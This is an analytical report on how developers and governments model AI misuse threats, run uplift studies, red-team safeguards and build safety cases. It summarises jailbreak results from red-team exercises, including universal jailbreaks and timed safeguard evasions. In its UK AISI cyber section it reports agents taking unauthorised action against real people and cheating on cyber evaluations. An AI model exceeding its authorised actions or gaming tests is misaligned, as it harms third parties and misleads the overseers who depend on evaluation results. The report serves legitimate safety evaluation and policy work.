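Cyber studies often need fewer human participants because, in many scenarios, the model carries out most of the attack itself. Evaluators can run it against an isolated copy of a network and see how far it gets. They still need participants when the profile describes a person using the model as an assistant, or when the attack depends on deceiving someone.

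### Known weaknesses of uplift studies

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) describes the problems that its 16 interviewees encountered. The interviews covered 16 studies. Six dealt mainly with biology, and seven examined, at least in part, what an attacker could do in the worst case. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the paper may miss problems specific to developers' own trials.

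The most basic difficulty is that researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students and professionals, who don't have the same motives or constraints. Researchers also have to restrict participants to a few methods to keep the study manageable. A model that gives no uplift with one method might still help with another.

Language models pose another problem of their own, because a company may change a model during a study. One interviewee found that a supposedly unchanged model had begun to refuse more requests. A three-month study might therefore measure two different products. Researchers can avoid this if the company agrees to keep one version fixed until the study ends.

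Participants in the control group may also cheat. Suppose the true success rate is 10% without the model and 30% with it, so U is 3. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses the model, that group's success rate rises to 15% and U appears to be only 2. Researchers can lend participants restricted laptops, block websites, or offer an amnesty afterwards so that those who cheated admit it and their data can be excluded.

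Experience with AI also affects how much a model helps someone. A person who has never used a chatbot may get little from it at first, but might do much better after six months of practice. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests giving trial participants time to learn how to use the model. Even then, a trial before release measures what people can do now, while the developer wants to know what attackers will be able to do over the next few years.

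Cheating and inexperience both tend to make uplift look smaller than it is. Refusals do too, if real attackers would know how to get around them. These errors are especially worrying in a safety test because they make a dangerous model look harmless. Other errors make uplift look larger than it is. For example, participants know whether they have the model, and those who do may try harder because they expect it to help.

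Small samples add to the risk of false reassurance. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a U of 5 as an example. Detecting an increase of that size, from a 2% success rate to 10%, would take about 225 people in each group. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants in total. If they were split evenly into two groups, the study would have less than a 50% chance of detecting the same increase. Studies that measure scores rather than rare successes can use fewer people, but a developer worried about catastrophic harm might also want to detect a doubling, which takes many more.

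For the same reason, Vaccaro and colleagues object to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They want researchers to set a limit in advance and show statistically that the effect falls within it. Researchers whose study is too small to show this would have to report an inconclusive result.

An average score can hide large gains by the few participants who matter most. Suppose 100 participants would each score 20 out of 100 without the model. With it, 96 still score 20 and four score 70. The average rises only to 22, but four people become far more capable. The institute therefore suggests looking closely at the highest performers.

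Readers need to know a study's time limit and its participants' skills to tell which attacker it represents, but they often cannot check these details. One interviewee complained that developers may not state in their published summaries whether participants had a day or a week. Three of the 16 studies will probably never be published, for security or commercial reasons.

NIST's November draft, SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, is specifically about such studies. Practitioners could use the comment period to press for common rules on control groups, which several interviewees wanted. In the meantime, developers should at least publish how their study's participants, tools and task correspond to the threat profile, leaving out any dangerous details.

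### Comments from Johns Hopkins

The most detailed response to the biological guidance is the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), submitted in March. The center welcomed Appendix D and thought most of the draft was carefully considered, but it wanted several changes.

It asked NIST to recommend studies of whether safeguards work. An uplift trial could include groups that use the same model with different levels of protection. If 10% of the control group succeeded, compared with 30% of those using an unprotected model and 14% of those using a protected one, the safeguards would have removed 16 of the 20 percentage points of uplift. The result would hold only for attackers no better at bypassing safeguards than the participants, so the fourth dimension of the actor profile also matters here.

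The center also wanted more attention to accidents. It expects well-meaning users to cause a significant share of the harm, for example by following a model's instructions without realising that a substance is toxic. Appendix D has only one sentence on this, suggesting that developers may consider unintentional harm by researchers without enough safety expertise. The concern is fair, but accidents fall outside the draft's definition of misuse. A developer would do better to write a separate profile for the careless researcher, who has expertise, time and materials but no malicious motive or reason to hide.

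The center thought the draft's advice on experiments was too mild. Appendix D says that organisations "typically find it valuable" to use safe substitutes when a task involves making dangerous agents. The center wanted NIST to recommend outright that developers not test the real task with dangerous agents that can spread. It feared that a developer might feel pressure to prove that a model's worrying answer was correct, and do hazardous research to find out. This is probably the center's strongest point, because such a test could cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

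The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted tests of how far a chatbot could help someone misuse specialised biological models, which non-experts find hard to use. Appendix D mentions these models briefly, among the tools that evaluators might give a general model during a test. If a chatbot can run them for the lone actor with limited expertise, that actor gains some of the trained scientist's abilities, and the developer would have to revise both profiles. The center also asked NIST to extend the guidance to the most capable biological models.

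Finally, the center suggested tying safeguards to levels of risk. Appendix D sorts capabilities by how useful they are for legitimate work. It proposes identity checks for those with many harmless uses, proof of a user's institution for more dangerous ones, and very restricted access for those with almost no legitimate use. But like Practice 2.1 in the main text, this scheme starts from the capability, so a developer that rated the lone actor's scenario High would not learn which safeguards to apply.

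## Governments sharing classified threat knowledge with developers

A developer profiling the lone actor or the violent group in Appendix D needs facts that it mostly can't collect. It can test its model's knowledge of laboratory work, but it doesn't know how many people are trying to make a weapon, how far they have got or what stopped them. Intelligence agencies and police forces know some of this, though much of what they know is secret, and they know little about unreleased models.

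The missing facts can matter more than a test result. In the earlier example, a model raised an untrained lone actor's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. If five such people make an attempt each year, the model adds 0.02 successes a year, or one every 50 years. With 100 people, it adds 0.4 a year, or two every five years, but the developer's test results would be the same.

### What Appendix D expects of each side

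The U.S. AI Safety Institute divided the work in Appendix D according to who knows what.

| Question | Who should supply the answer |
|---|---|
| What can the model do, and which barriers could it lower? | Developer |
| Who might attempt an attack, and how likely is an attempt? | Government |
| What decides whether such people succeed? | Government, with outside experts |
| Which scenarios deserve detailed study? | Both |

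Government agencies can give developers threat profiles to use in their tests. The institute mentioned state and local authorities and law enforcement as well as intelligence services.

All of this is optional. Appendix D doesn't name an office for developers to ask, set a deadline for a reply or explain what to write if no reply comes. The institute said only that future work may explore how public and private risk assessments can fit together. Until then, a developer without government help has to rely on published cases and its own experts, and should mark the number of likely attackers as an assumption.

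The institute also suggested that a developer can usually publish how it built its scenarios, its broad categories of actor, the factors it used to rank scenarios and how it chose its experts. It may want to limit access to detailed profiles, risk estimates for particular scenarios, newly discovered routes to harm and information about specific pathogens. For example, readers of the public version would learn that the developer had estimated the number of attempts, but not the estimate itself. Developers decide case by case what to publish and may consult the government first.

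### The 2024 memorandum, TRAINS and the testing agreements

President Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 made the U.S. AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for developers and directed it to arrange voluntary tests of models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, was to develop classified tests of how far models could help with cyberattacks. The Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

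In November 2024 the institute set up a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) to connect these agencies. Its members came from the Defense Department (including NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests and carry out risk assessments and red-teaming together. This design makes sense for developers, who can deal with one civilian office instead of half a dozen secretive ones. But the members were all government bodies, so the task force did not itself give developers threat information.

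The institute needed agreements with the companies to do that, and it signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. More companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed in May 2026 to give the government access for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

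Under such an agreement, the developer gives the government its model and learns about attackers indirectly, from the tasks the testers choose and what they report. If government testers spend most of a week on one type of industrial equipment, the developer might guess that somebody wants to attack it, but a guess is a poor basis for a threat profile. An agreement would be more useful if it also required the testers to describe, at least broadly, the attacker they had in mind.

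### A classifier for nuclear questions

The National Nuclear Security Administration's (NNSA) work with Anthropic is the clearest example of classified knowledge reaching a product. American law restricts much information about nuclear weapon design no matter who produces it, so a company can't just hire physicists to write a realistic test for its model.

NNSA specialists began testing Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The agency later drew up a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear technology from a harmless one, such as a student's question about reactors. It wrote the list at a level of secrecy that allowed it to share it with Anthropic's engineers, who used it to build a classifier, a program that automatically sorts conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. On artificial conversations,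 it caught 94.8% of those about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones.

These are good figures, but how much protection they imply depends on how Anthropic responds to a detection. If each harmful conversation has a 5.2% chance of going undetected, independently of the others, someone who tries ten times has a 41% chance of getting at least one past the classifier but almost no chance of getting all ten past it. The classifier therefore protects much better if one detection leads to an investigation of the whole account than if it only blocks that conversation.

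A system that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise some in use. If the test included 100 harmless conversations, for example, the true false-alarm rate could be about 3%, or 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. Artificial conversations may also be easier to sort than real ones.

NNSA's list helped Anthropic recognise dangerous questions without revealing the secrets behind them. But the list was a safeguard, and a threat profile would need other information, such as who is likely to ask, what they already have and which step they are stuck on. A government willing to share signs of danger may still be unwilling to share that information.

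### UK AISI and the British security agencies

Britain has brought people with knowledge of threats into UK AISI, the body that tests models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article, reported that UK AISI had roughly 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was formerly a senior AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Testers with that background can design realistic attacks without showing developers classified files.

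UK AISI publishes many of its methods, but it keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. It works with the national security agencies to identify new threats and tells developers about weaknesses in their safeguards. In the spring of 2026, for example, its red team took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips. The team passes such results to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

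UK AISI has no regulatory power, so its access to models depends on the companies' goodwill. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it access to Mythos, a model the company had withheld from the public for fear that it could find and exploit flaws in networks worldwide. No other government organisation outside the United States got access for safety testing. The Star noted that UK AISI's researchers are not told how the leading models are trained. They may therefore know a great deal about an attacker but have to work out a model's abilities by testing it.

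### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the NSA a larger role in testing. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the arrangement voluntary in form but noted that it included classified benchmarks run by the NSA and a government review before release. The order deals with cyber abilities, so it offers little to a developer worried about biological weapons.

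Agencies had until 1 August to create a classified process for measuring those abilities and to decide which models count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director has a leading role in this work, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). A developer may then give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners receive it. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The partners get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. The order also requires protections for the developer's intellectual property and confidential information, according to NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026). It states that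 it does not create mandatory licensing.

The government promises the developer much less in return. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, pointed out that the government will share its results only "as appropriate" and has no deadline for responding. The order doesn't define a standard for designating a model, and the record is classified, so a developer would find it hard to challenge a designation.

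A secret threshold of this kind depends on a threat model, because someone had to decide which attacks matter and how much help is too much. A developer that hears only that its model is "covered" can't tell whether NSA is worried about gangs attacking hospitals or a foreign state attacking power stations, so it can't choose safeguards for that threat.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by the deadline but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The White House had still not released the document when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) on 10 September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had seen a preview, while open-source developers were mostly left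 out.

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026), a critic of the policy, writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed very little. The administration later refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement it made that month, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

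The reviews seem to have had consequences. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime.

### Cryptographic weaknesses: developers warn the government

Developers also share information with governments, and in 2026 they did so about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank logins, messages and other data private.

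At first Anthropic published its findings. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that its researchers had discovered with a Mythos model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on existing attacks against a cut-down version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

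Outsiders could check the HAWK attack more easily than the AES result. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone could run the HAWK attack's code and see whether it recovered keys. A computer-checked proof would help with the AES result, but human experts would often still need to confirm that it proved the right theorem.

Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google later told NSA and CAISSI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, VandeHei reported, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. NSA asked them to pause. All three did, according to sources in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The report dated Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November.

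On 2 December, NSA publicly urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. In a joint statement with two other US offices, NSA said companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but these did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". British and Australian agencies joined the call for a faster move (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). NSA did not specify which systems were affected (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

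Three days later the two companies gave their own account in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They were also strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

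Each side contributed knowledge that the other lacked. The companies knew what their models had found and roughly what a further step might require. Intelligence officials had a view of who might want the work, and VandeHei reported that they feared, among other things, that China could steal it. A threat profile combining the two would describe a well-resourced state stealing a developer's research, which is a different problem from a customer asking a chatbot to break a code. The companies tightened security around their most capable models.

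The disagreement over pausing research depends on how soon adversaries would get the same results anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If a rival state is six months from the same result, a pause in American laboratories achieves little and may deprive defenders of a warning. A pause achieves much more if the rival is five years away and would have to steal the work. Intelligence agencies may have evidence of how close rivals are, but readers of the public statements can't judge that.

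*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to tell how severe the threat was, and that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. When Anthropic announced a separate, theoretical attack on post-quantum standards earlier that week, independent cryptographers could say that it wasn't practical, but they couldn't assess the discoveries that the companies kept secret.

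NSA is considering further controls, including security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry, limits on what customers can do with commercial models, and a first look for the agency at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption. But a first look would put NSA in an awkward position, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them and may sometimes gain from a weakness nobody else knows about.

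### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Governments have clear reasons to keep detailed threat profiles and tests secret. If an agency reveals that several groups failed at the same step, the next group learns where to concentrate its effort. A profile can also expose the agency's source, for example if only one supplier knew about a failed purchase. A secret test stays useful for longer because its questions are less likely to end up in a model's training data.

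Some of the disadvantages of sharing classified threat knowledge fall on people outside the arrangement, who can't check whether an agency's picture of attackers is ten years old or comes from a single case. Smaller developers may have no one with a security clearance, and foreign ones may never be offered the information. This weakens the protection for everyone, because an attacker can choose the model whose developer knew least about the threats.

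Even when a developer is well informed, customers and foreign regulators can't tell whether its threat profile is careful if the profile came from an intelligence agency and is secret. The developer also can't easily defend a decision to release or withhold a model if the main reason is classified.

There are strong reasons to keep routes to a weapon, sources and unpatched weaknesses secret, but much weaker reasons to hide the rules of the process. An attacker would learn almost nothing from how long a review takes, which companies have read the framework or whether a developer can appeal. The White House could publish those parts and keep the benchmarks classified. VandeHei called the government's handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive, but also found it unclear why the administration keeps its heavier regulation secret.

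### Cleared staff, sanitised profiles and government tests

Developers can partly remedy some of these drawbacks by employing people with security clearances, as Homeland Security proposed for red teams working on weapons. These employees can read an agency's full assessment and correct the developer's assumptions. But if they learn that a scenario is much more likely than the company thought, they may only be able to tell colleagues to raise its rating, without explaining why. The company's own reviewers would then have the same difficulty as the public in evaluating the rating.

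Agencies can also write sanitised profiles, which leave out names, sources and dangerous steps. An invented case shows how much could survive.

| Part of the profile | Agency's file | Version for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Two named brothers in a named city | Two people, one with a chemistry degree |
| Money | Bank records showing $38,000 | Between $20,000 and $50,000 |
| Obstacle | A named supplier refused their third order | Buying materials, although they understood the method |
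| Evidence | An informant and intercepted messages | One case in the past two years, high confidence |

A developer could use the second version to choose suitable participants for an uplift study and to focus on help with purchasing, which a chemistry quiz would not test. The last row matters because a developer might otherwise treat one case as typical. An agency could send the same page to small companies and trusted foreign developers, and perhaps publish it.

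General warnings are easier to release but less useful for this purpose. In June 2026, intelligence agencies warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems could be months away and urged company boards to make sure their defences would work in a real incident (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). A board can act on that advice, but a developer still wouldn't know which attacker its red team should imitate.

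When even a sanitised profile would reveal too much, the government can run the test itself. The developer then needs more than a "fail" to know what to fix. NSA might report that a model completed four of six stages of an attack on industrial equipment and that its safeguards stopped none of them, without naming the equipment. It could add the model version, the date, the testers' time limit and the general type of attacker, and let the developer show this summary to customers and regulators. They would still have to trust NSA's choice of test, but they would know which model it had tested and against what sort of threat.

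## The UK AI Security Institute's published approach

UK AISI, a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, publishes enough for outsiders to follow most of the steps it takes to turn a threat into a test, whereas the NSA keeps its tests of AI models classified. Readers have to piece the institute's method together from a research agenda, papers and blog posts.

### Choosing the risks

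In *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025), UK AISI favours studying risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and that the most advanced AI would make particularly worse. It also prefers problems that a government research body is best placed to work on. It chose six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, the resilience of society, and AI's influence on people.

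In October 2024, UK AISI described its misuse tests as focused on chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, so ordinary crime, which includes cases like the invoice gang, is a fairly recent addition.

A developer shouldn't simply copy the list. UK AISI can leave a serious risk to another body better placed to reduce it, but a developer can't hand over responsibility for the misuse of its own model in the same way.

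### Breaking a crime into stages

UK AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* (2025) describes how its researchers model criminal misuse. They ask what AI adds to criminals' tools now and what it could add in the future. They choose types of crime, then look for the stages at which AI could make criminals more successful, faster or able to reach many more victims. Police, the Home Office and national security officials contribute what they know about how criminals work. The researchers compare what AI adds with what a criminal could already do using the internet or the dark web.

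In an early and rather crude test, UK AISI wrote requests for help with crime, such as how to embezzle from an employer without the auditors noticing, and reworded them many times. It gave the requests to several models and had another model classify each reply as a refusal, an unsubstantial answer or a substantial one. This showed how readily the models complied. UK AISI acknowledged that the test did not show whether the advice would work, and that it used single questions, although criminals rarely stop at one.

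*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) went much further. The UK AISI team worked with police and policy experts to choose three crimes: romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. For each crime, they imagined a person without technical skills, a person with such skills, and an organised group. They divided fraud into six stages, shown here with examples for the chief executive scam.

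| Stage | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Planning and preparation | Choose a company and a method |
| Intelligence gathering | Find out who approves payments |
| Falsification | Imitate the chief executive's emails |
| Engagement and execution | Persuade an employee to send money |
| Evasion | Avoid whatever would raise an alert |
| Scaling | Approach many companies at once |

The researchers wrote an opening question and a follow-up for each stage, making twelve prompts per conversation. In one version the user admits to planning a crime, and in the other they give an innocent reason, such as preparing a security talk. Another model graded each reply from 1 to 6 on two scales: how ready the material was to use and how far it went beyond a web search. On the first scale, a refusal scores 1, generic information 2, and material ready for immediate use 4.

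Across 14 models and 20,088 test replies, 88.5% scored 1 or 2 for readiness to use, and only 5.6% scored 4 or more. Giving an innocent reason for a request raised the average score by 0.86 points. Mai and colleagues concluded that the models gave fraudsters fairly little help unless someone tried hard to get round the safeguards.

The study included two downloadable models that someone had retrained to remove their safeguards. On those, 22.5% of replies scored 4 or more, or about 2.7 in a conversation of twelve replies, compared with 0.7 across all the models. A determined fraudster would pick the most helpful model available, so their experience would probably be closer to the higher figure than to the average.

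The replies varied very little across the three types of actor, but skill could still matter a great deal in a real fraud. The study had no human subjects, so it couldn't show whether an organised group would do more than a beginner with the same draft email.

The web-search comparison is also weak because it relies on experts' judgment of what a search would find, as Mai and colleagues acknowledged. UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary for general readers, nevertheless equates the risk from low-scoring replies with the risk from a basic internet search. To establish that the risks are equal, the researchers would have needed a group of people using only a search engine.

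There is no separate stage for moving the money, although the invoice gang could fail at that step however good its emails were. UK AISI's agenda includes a plan to look for "load bearing activities" in its risk models, and bank accounts would be an obvious candidate. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so UK AISI should also repeat the test on current ones.

### Cyber tests and expert probing

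UK AISI follows the same order for cyberattacks. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and other government specialists to identify scenarios that could cause serious harm. It then defines the capabilities a model would need in each scenario and studies how much expertise an actor would need to elicit them. By May 2025 it had built more than 80 automated tests, the hardest at roughly the level of a human expert.

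Automated tests are quick but often underestimate what a model can do. UK AISI therefore has teams of cyber and AI specialists work with the model directly, which it calls expert probing. They look for the limit of the model's abilities and the least human help it needs to finish a task. The amount of help is especially useful for a threat model, because a beginner can't supply an expert's hints.

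Realistic tests can be dangerous. In 2026, UK AISI gave agents internet access during an attack on a simulated network, so that they could find their own tools as a real attacker would. According to OpenAI, it also switched off the filters that normally catch cyber misuse. UK AISI later disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has also found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so a high score may partly reflect a shortcut that wouldn't work on a real network.

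### From a biology score to a novice's chances

In December 2025 UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests on more than 30 models. AISI doesn't appear to have published a second edition as of late November 2026.

On open-ended biology questions, people with PhDs scored 38% and the best models scored roughly 61%. These scores don't show who could now cause harm that they couldn't before.

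In one experiment, UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for work with a virus. Some used leading AI models and others used only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean 4.7 times as many successes. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% would have succeeded with a model. If 50% had succeeded, it would be about 82% with a model.

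Because this result specifies an actor, a baseline and a step, a developer can use it directly in a threat profile. It should raise the estimate for an untrained lone actor at the planning stage. It changes little for a trained scientist, and both still face the operational barriers. UK AISI reported that novices in its internal studies had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and said it aimed to publish more of those results.

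### What UK AISI withholds

UK AISI is open about how much it withholds. In its agenda, it omits the details of its work on dual-use science and says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and objectives. The Trends Report leaves out the details of high-risk tasks. Mai and colleagues didn't publish their detailed map of where AI could help at each stage of a fraud, and they offer the prompts and full grading scales only to verified researchers. UK AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that, until December 2025, it shared its results mainly with government and AI companies.

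Outsiders can therefore check the method much better than the threat model. They know that fraud has six stages, but not where UK AISI expects AI to help most, so they can't judge whether the twelve prompts cover the right things. This secrecy is easy to defend in biology but harder to defend for romance scams, because scammers presumably know the stages already. Learning where AI helps could still save them some trial and error, though.

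### A safety case for cyberattacks

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear plants and railways have long needed safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for safety cases about cyberattacks. The team came from UK AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The template uses an "inability" argument, which is that a model can't help attackers enough to matter, even without safeguards.

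The developer starts with a claim too broad to test and breaks it into narrower claims until it can produce evidence for each. The threat model determines how the developer divides the claim.

| Step | Claim in the example | Evidence | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | The model poses no unacceptable risk of familiar kinds of cyberattack | Research and expert advice on the relevant scenarios | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
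| Actor and target | The model can't make a technical non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding or exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure | Scores on suitable proxy tasks | The tasks may not reflect a real attack |
| Proxy task | Security puzzles are a good stand-in for that work | Trials with people at each skill level, and expert opinion | The developer may pick puzzles that its model does badly |
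| Result | The model stays below the apprentice threshold | Test results and independent review | Testers may not get the model's best performance |

The puzzles are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must find text hidden in a computer system. Goemans and colleagues call the possible failures "defeaters" and want developers to state them openly. This is probably the most useful practice in the template, because a critic can then challenge a particular claim instead of the developer's general assurance.

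They advise developers to test at least the scenarios that need the least skill. If a model can't turn a non-expert into an apprentice, it is unlikely to be of much concern in the other scenarios. This saves a great deal of work, but the reasoning applies better to the skill attackers need than to the number of attacks they can carry out. A model that is no use to a beginner might still save an experienced gang a fifth of its time, which would allow 25% more attacks, according to the arithmetic in NIST's cyber appendix. Goemans and colleagues listed larger and more frequent attacks as a subject for further research.

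Nobody can test a model on a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet, so the template covers such attacks with monitoring after release and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. That plan can't work once people have downloaded the weights, and a company may be reluctant to withdraw a profitable product.

The template also treats each claim as either true or false. If an argument needs five independent claims and the developer is 90% sure of each, the developer should be only 59% sure that all five are true. Goemans and colleagues suggested that later versions attach probabilities to the claims, which would make this kind of weakness visible.

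### The inability argument in late 2026

The apprentice threshold looked reasonably safe when UK AISI started testing in late 2023, when models completed fewer than 9% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks. By December 2025, the best models completed half of them on average, and one had completed tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. A non-expert with a model that can complete half of these apprentice-level tasks has already gained much of what the template's claim rules out.

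UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The change raises the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. In the spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company from start to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

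In December 2026, two OpenAI models completed UK AISI's hardest cyber test, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research (Digital Journal, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* notes that the testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that the NCSC now considers cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

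Developers of the strongest models can hardly use the inability argument for cyberattacks any more. Developers of weaker models still can, and perhaps the argument also works for narrow claims about the strongest models, such as that they can't attack one type of industrial equipment. Such claims will need frequent retesting.

The failure of this argument does not show that a model is dangerous. UK AISI's simulated networks have lacked active defenders who notice an intruder and respond, as The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* pointed out about tests earlier in 2026. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that assessors also have to examine how attackers operate and the impact of an attack.

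### Arguing from safeguards

Once a model has dangerous capabilities, its developer has to argue that safeguards will prevent their misuse. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same switch, from an inability case to a "control" case. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) gives developers five steps for testing whether the safeguards are good enough:

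1. State what the safeguards must prevent, preferably with the threat actors and any assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that keep attackers out, those that limit what users can get from the system, and those that keep the protection working over time.
3. Gather evidence, for example from red teams, and have outsiders collect or review it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

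UK AISI's example of a requirement is that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. Developers probably can't meet this requirement literally, because by December 2025 UK AISI had found a "universal jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that works for many harmful requests, in every system it had tested.

A developer can test the requirement once it specifies an actor and assumptions. For example, the requirement might say that a person with a paid account, two days and no experience of evading safeguards must not be able to get a working attack on a company's network from the model. The developer might assume that the weights are secret and that no one has published a way around the safeguards.

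UK AISI's results show that whether a model meets a requirement can depend on these details. Its experts took 10 minutes to get round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours with a model released six months later. Only the newer model could meet a requirement to resist an expert for an hour, and neither would meet a requirement to resist one for a whole day. The 10-minute attack also used a publicly known weakness, so an assumption that no such weakness existed would have been false.

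The developer should write all this down before testing, because afterwards they might be tempted to describe an attacker just weak enough to have failed. UK AISI calls including the actors and assumptions "valuable", which seems too mild. The guidance doesn't cover theft of the model.

UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) introduces a way to turn red-team results into an estimate of risk. The full argument is in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which UK AISI wrote with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. The red team measures how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. An "uplift model" then combines that measurement with capability tests and a threat model to estimate how much misuse the safeguards discourage.

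Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 people a year try to use a model for extortion and that 10% of them, or 20 people, would succeed without safeguards. The red team finds that evading the safeguards takes a week. If 80% give up because of the delay, 40 continue and four succeed. If somebody then publishes a shortcut and only 30% give up, 140 continue and 14 succeed. A developer that had set a limit of five successes a year would then exceed it.

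The developer therefore has to keep watching for new attacks and respond before the risk passes its limit. The example safety case allows a month for this, an arbitrary figure that stands in for the developer's own estimate. The 80% of attackers assumed to give up is probably the weakest number in the calculation. The red team can measure the week of effort, but the share who give up depends on the attackers' patience and motives, which come from the threat model.

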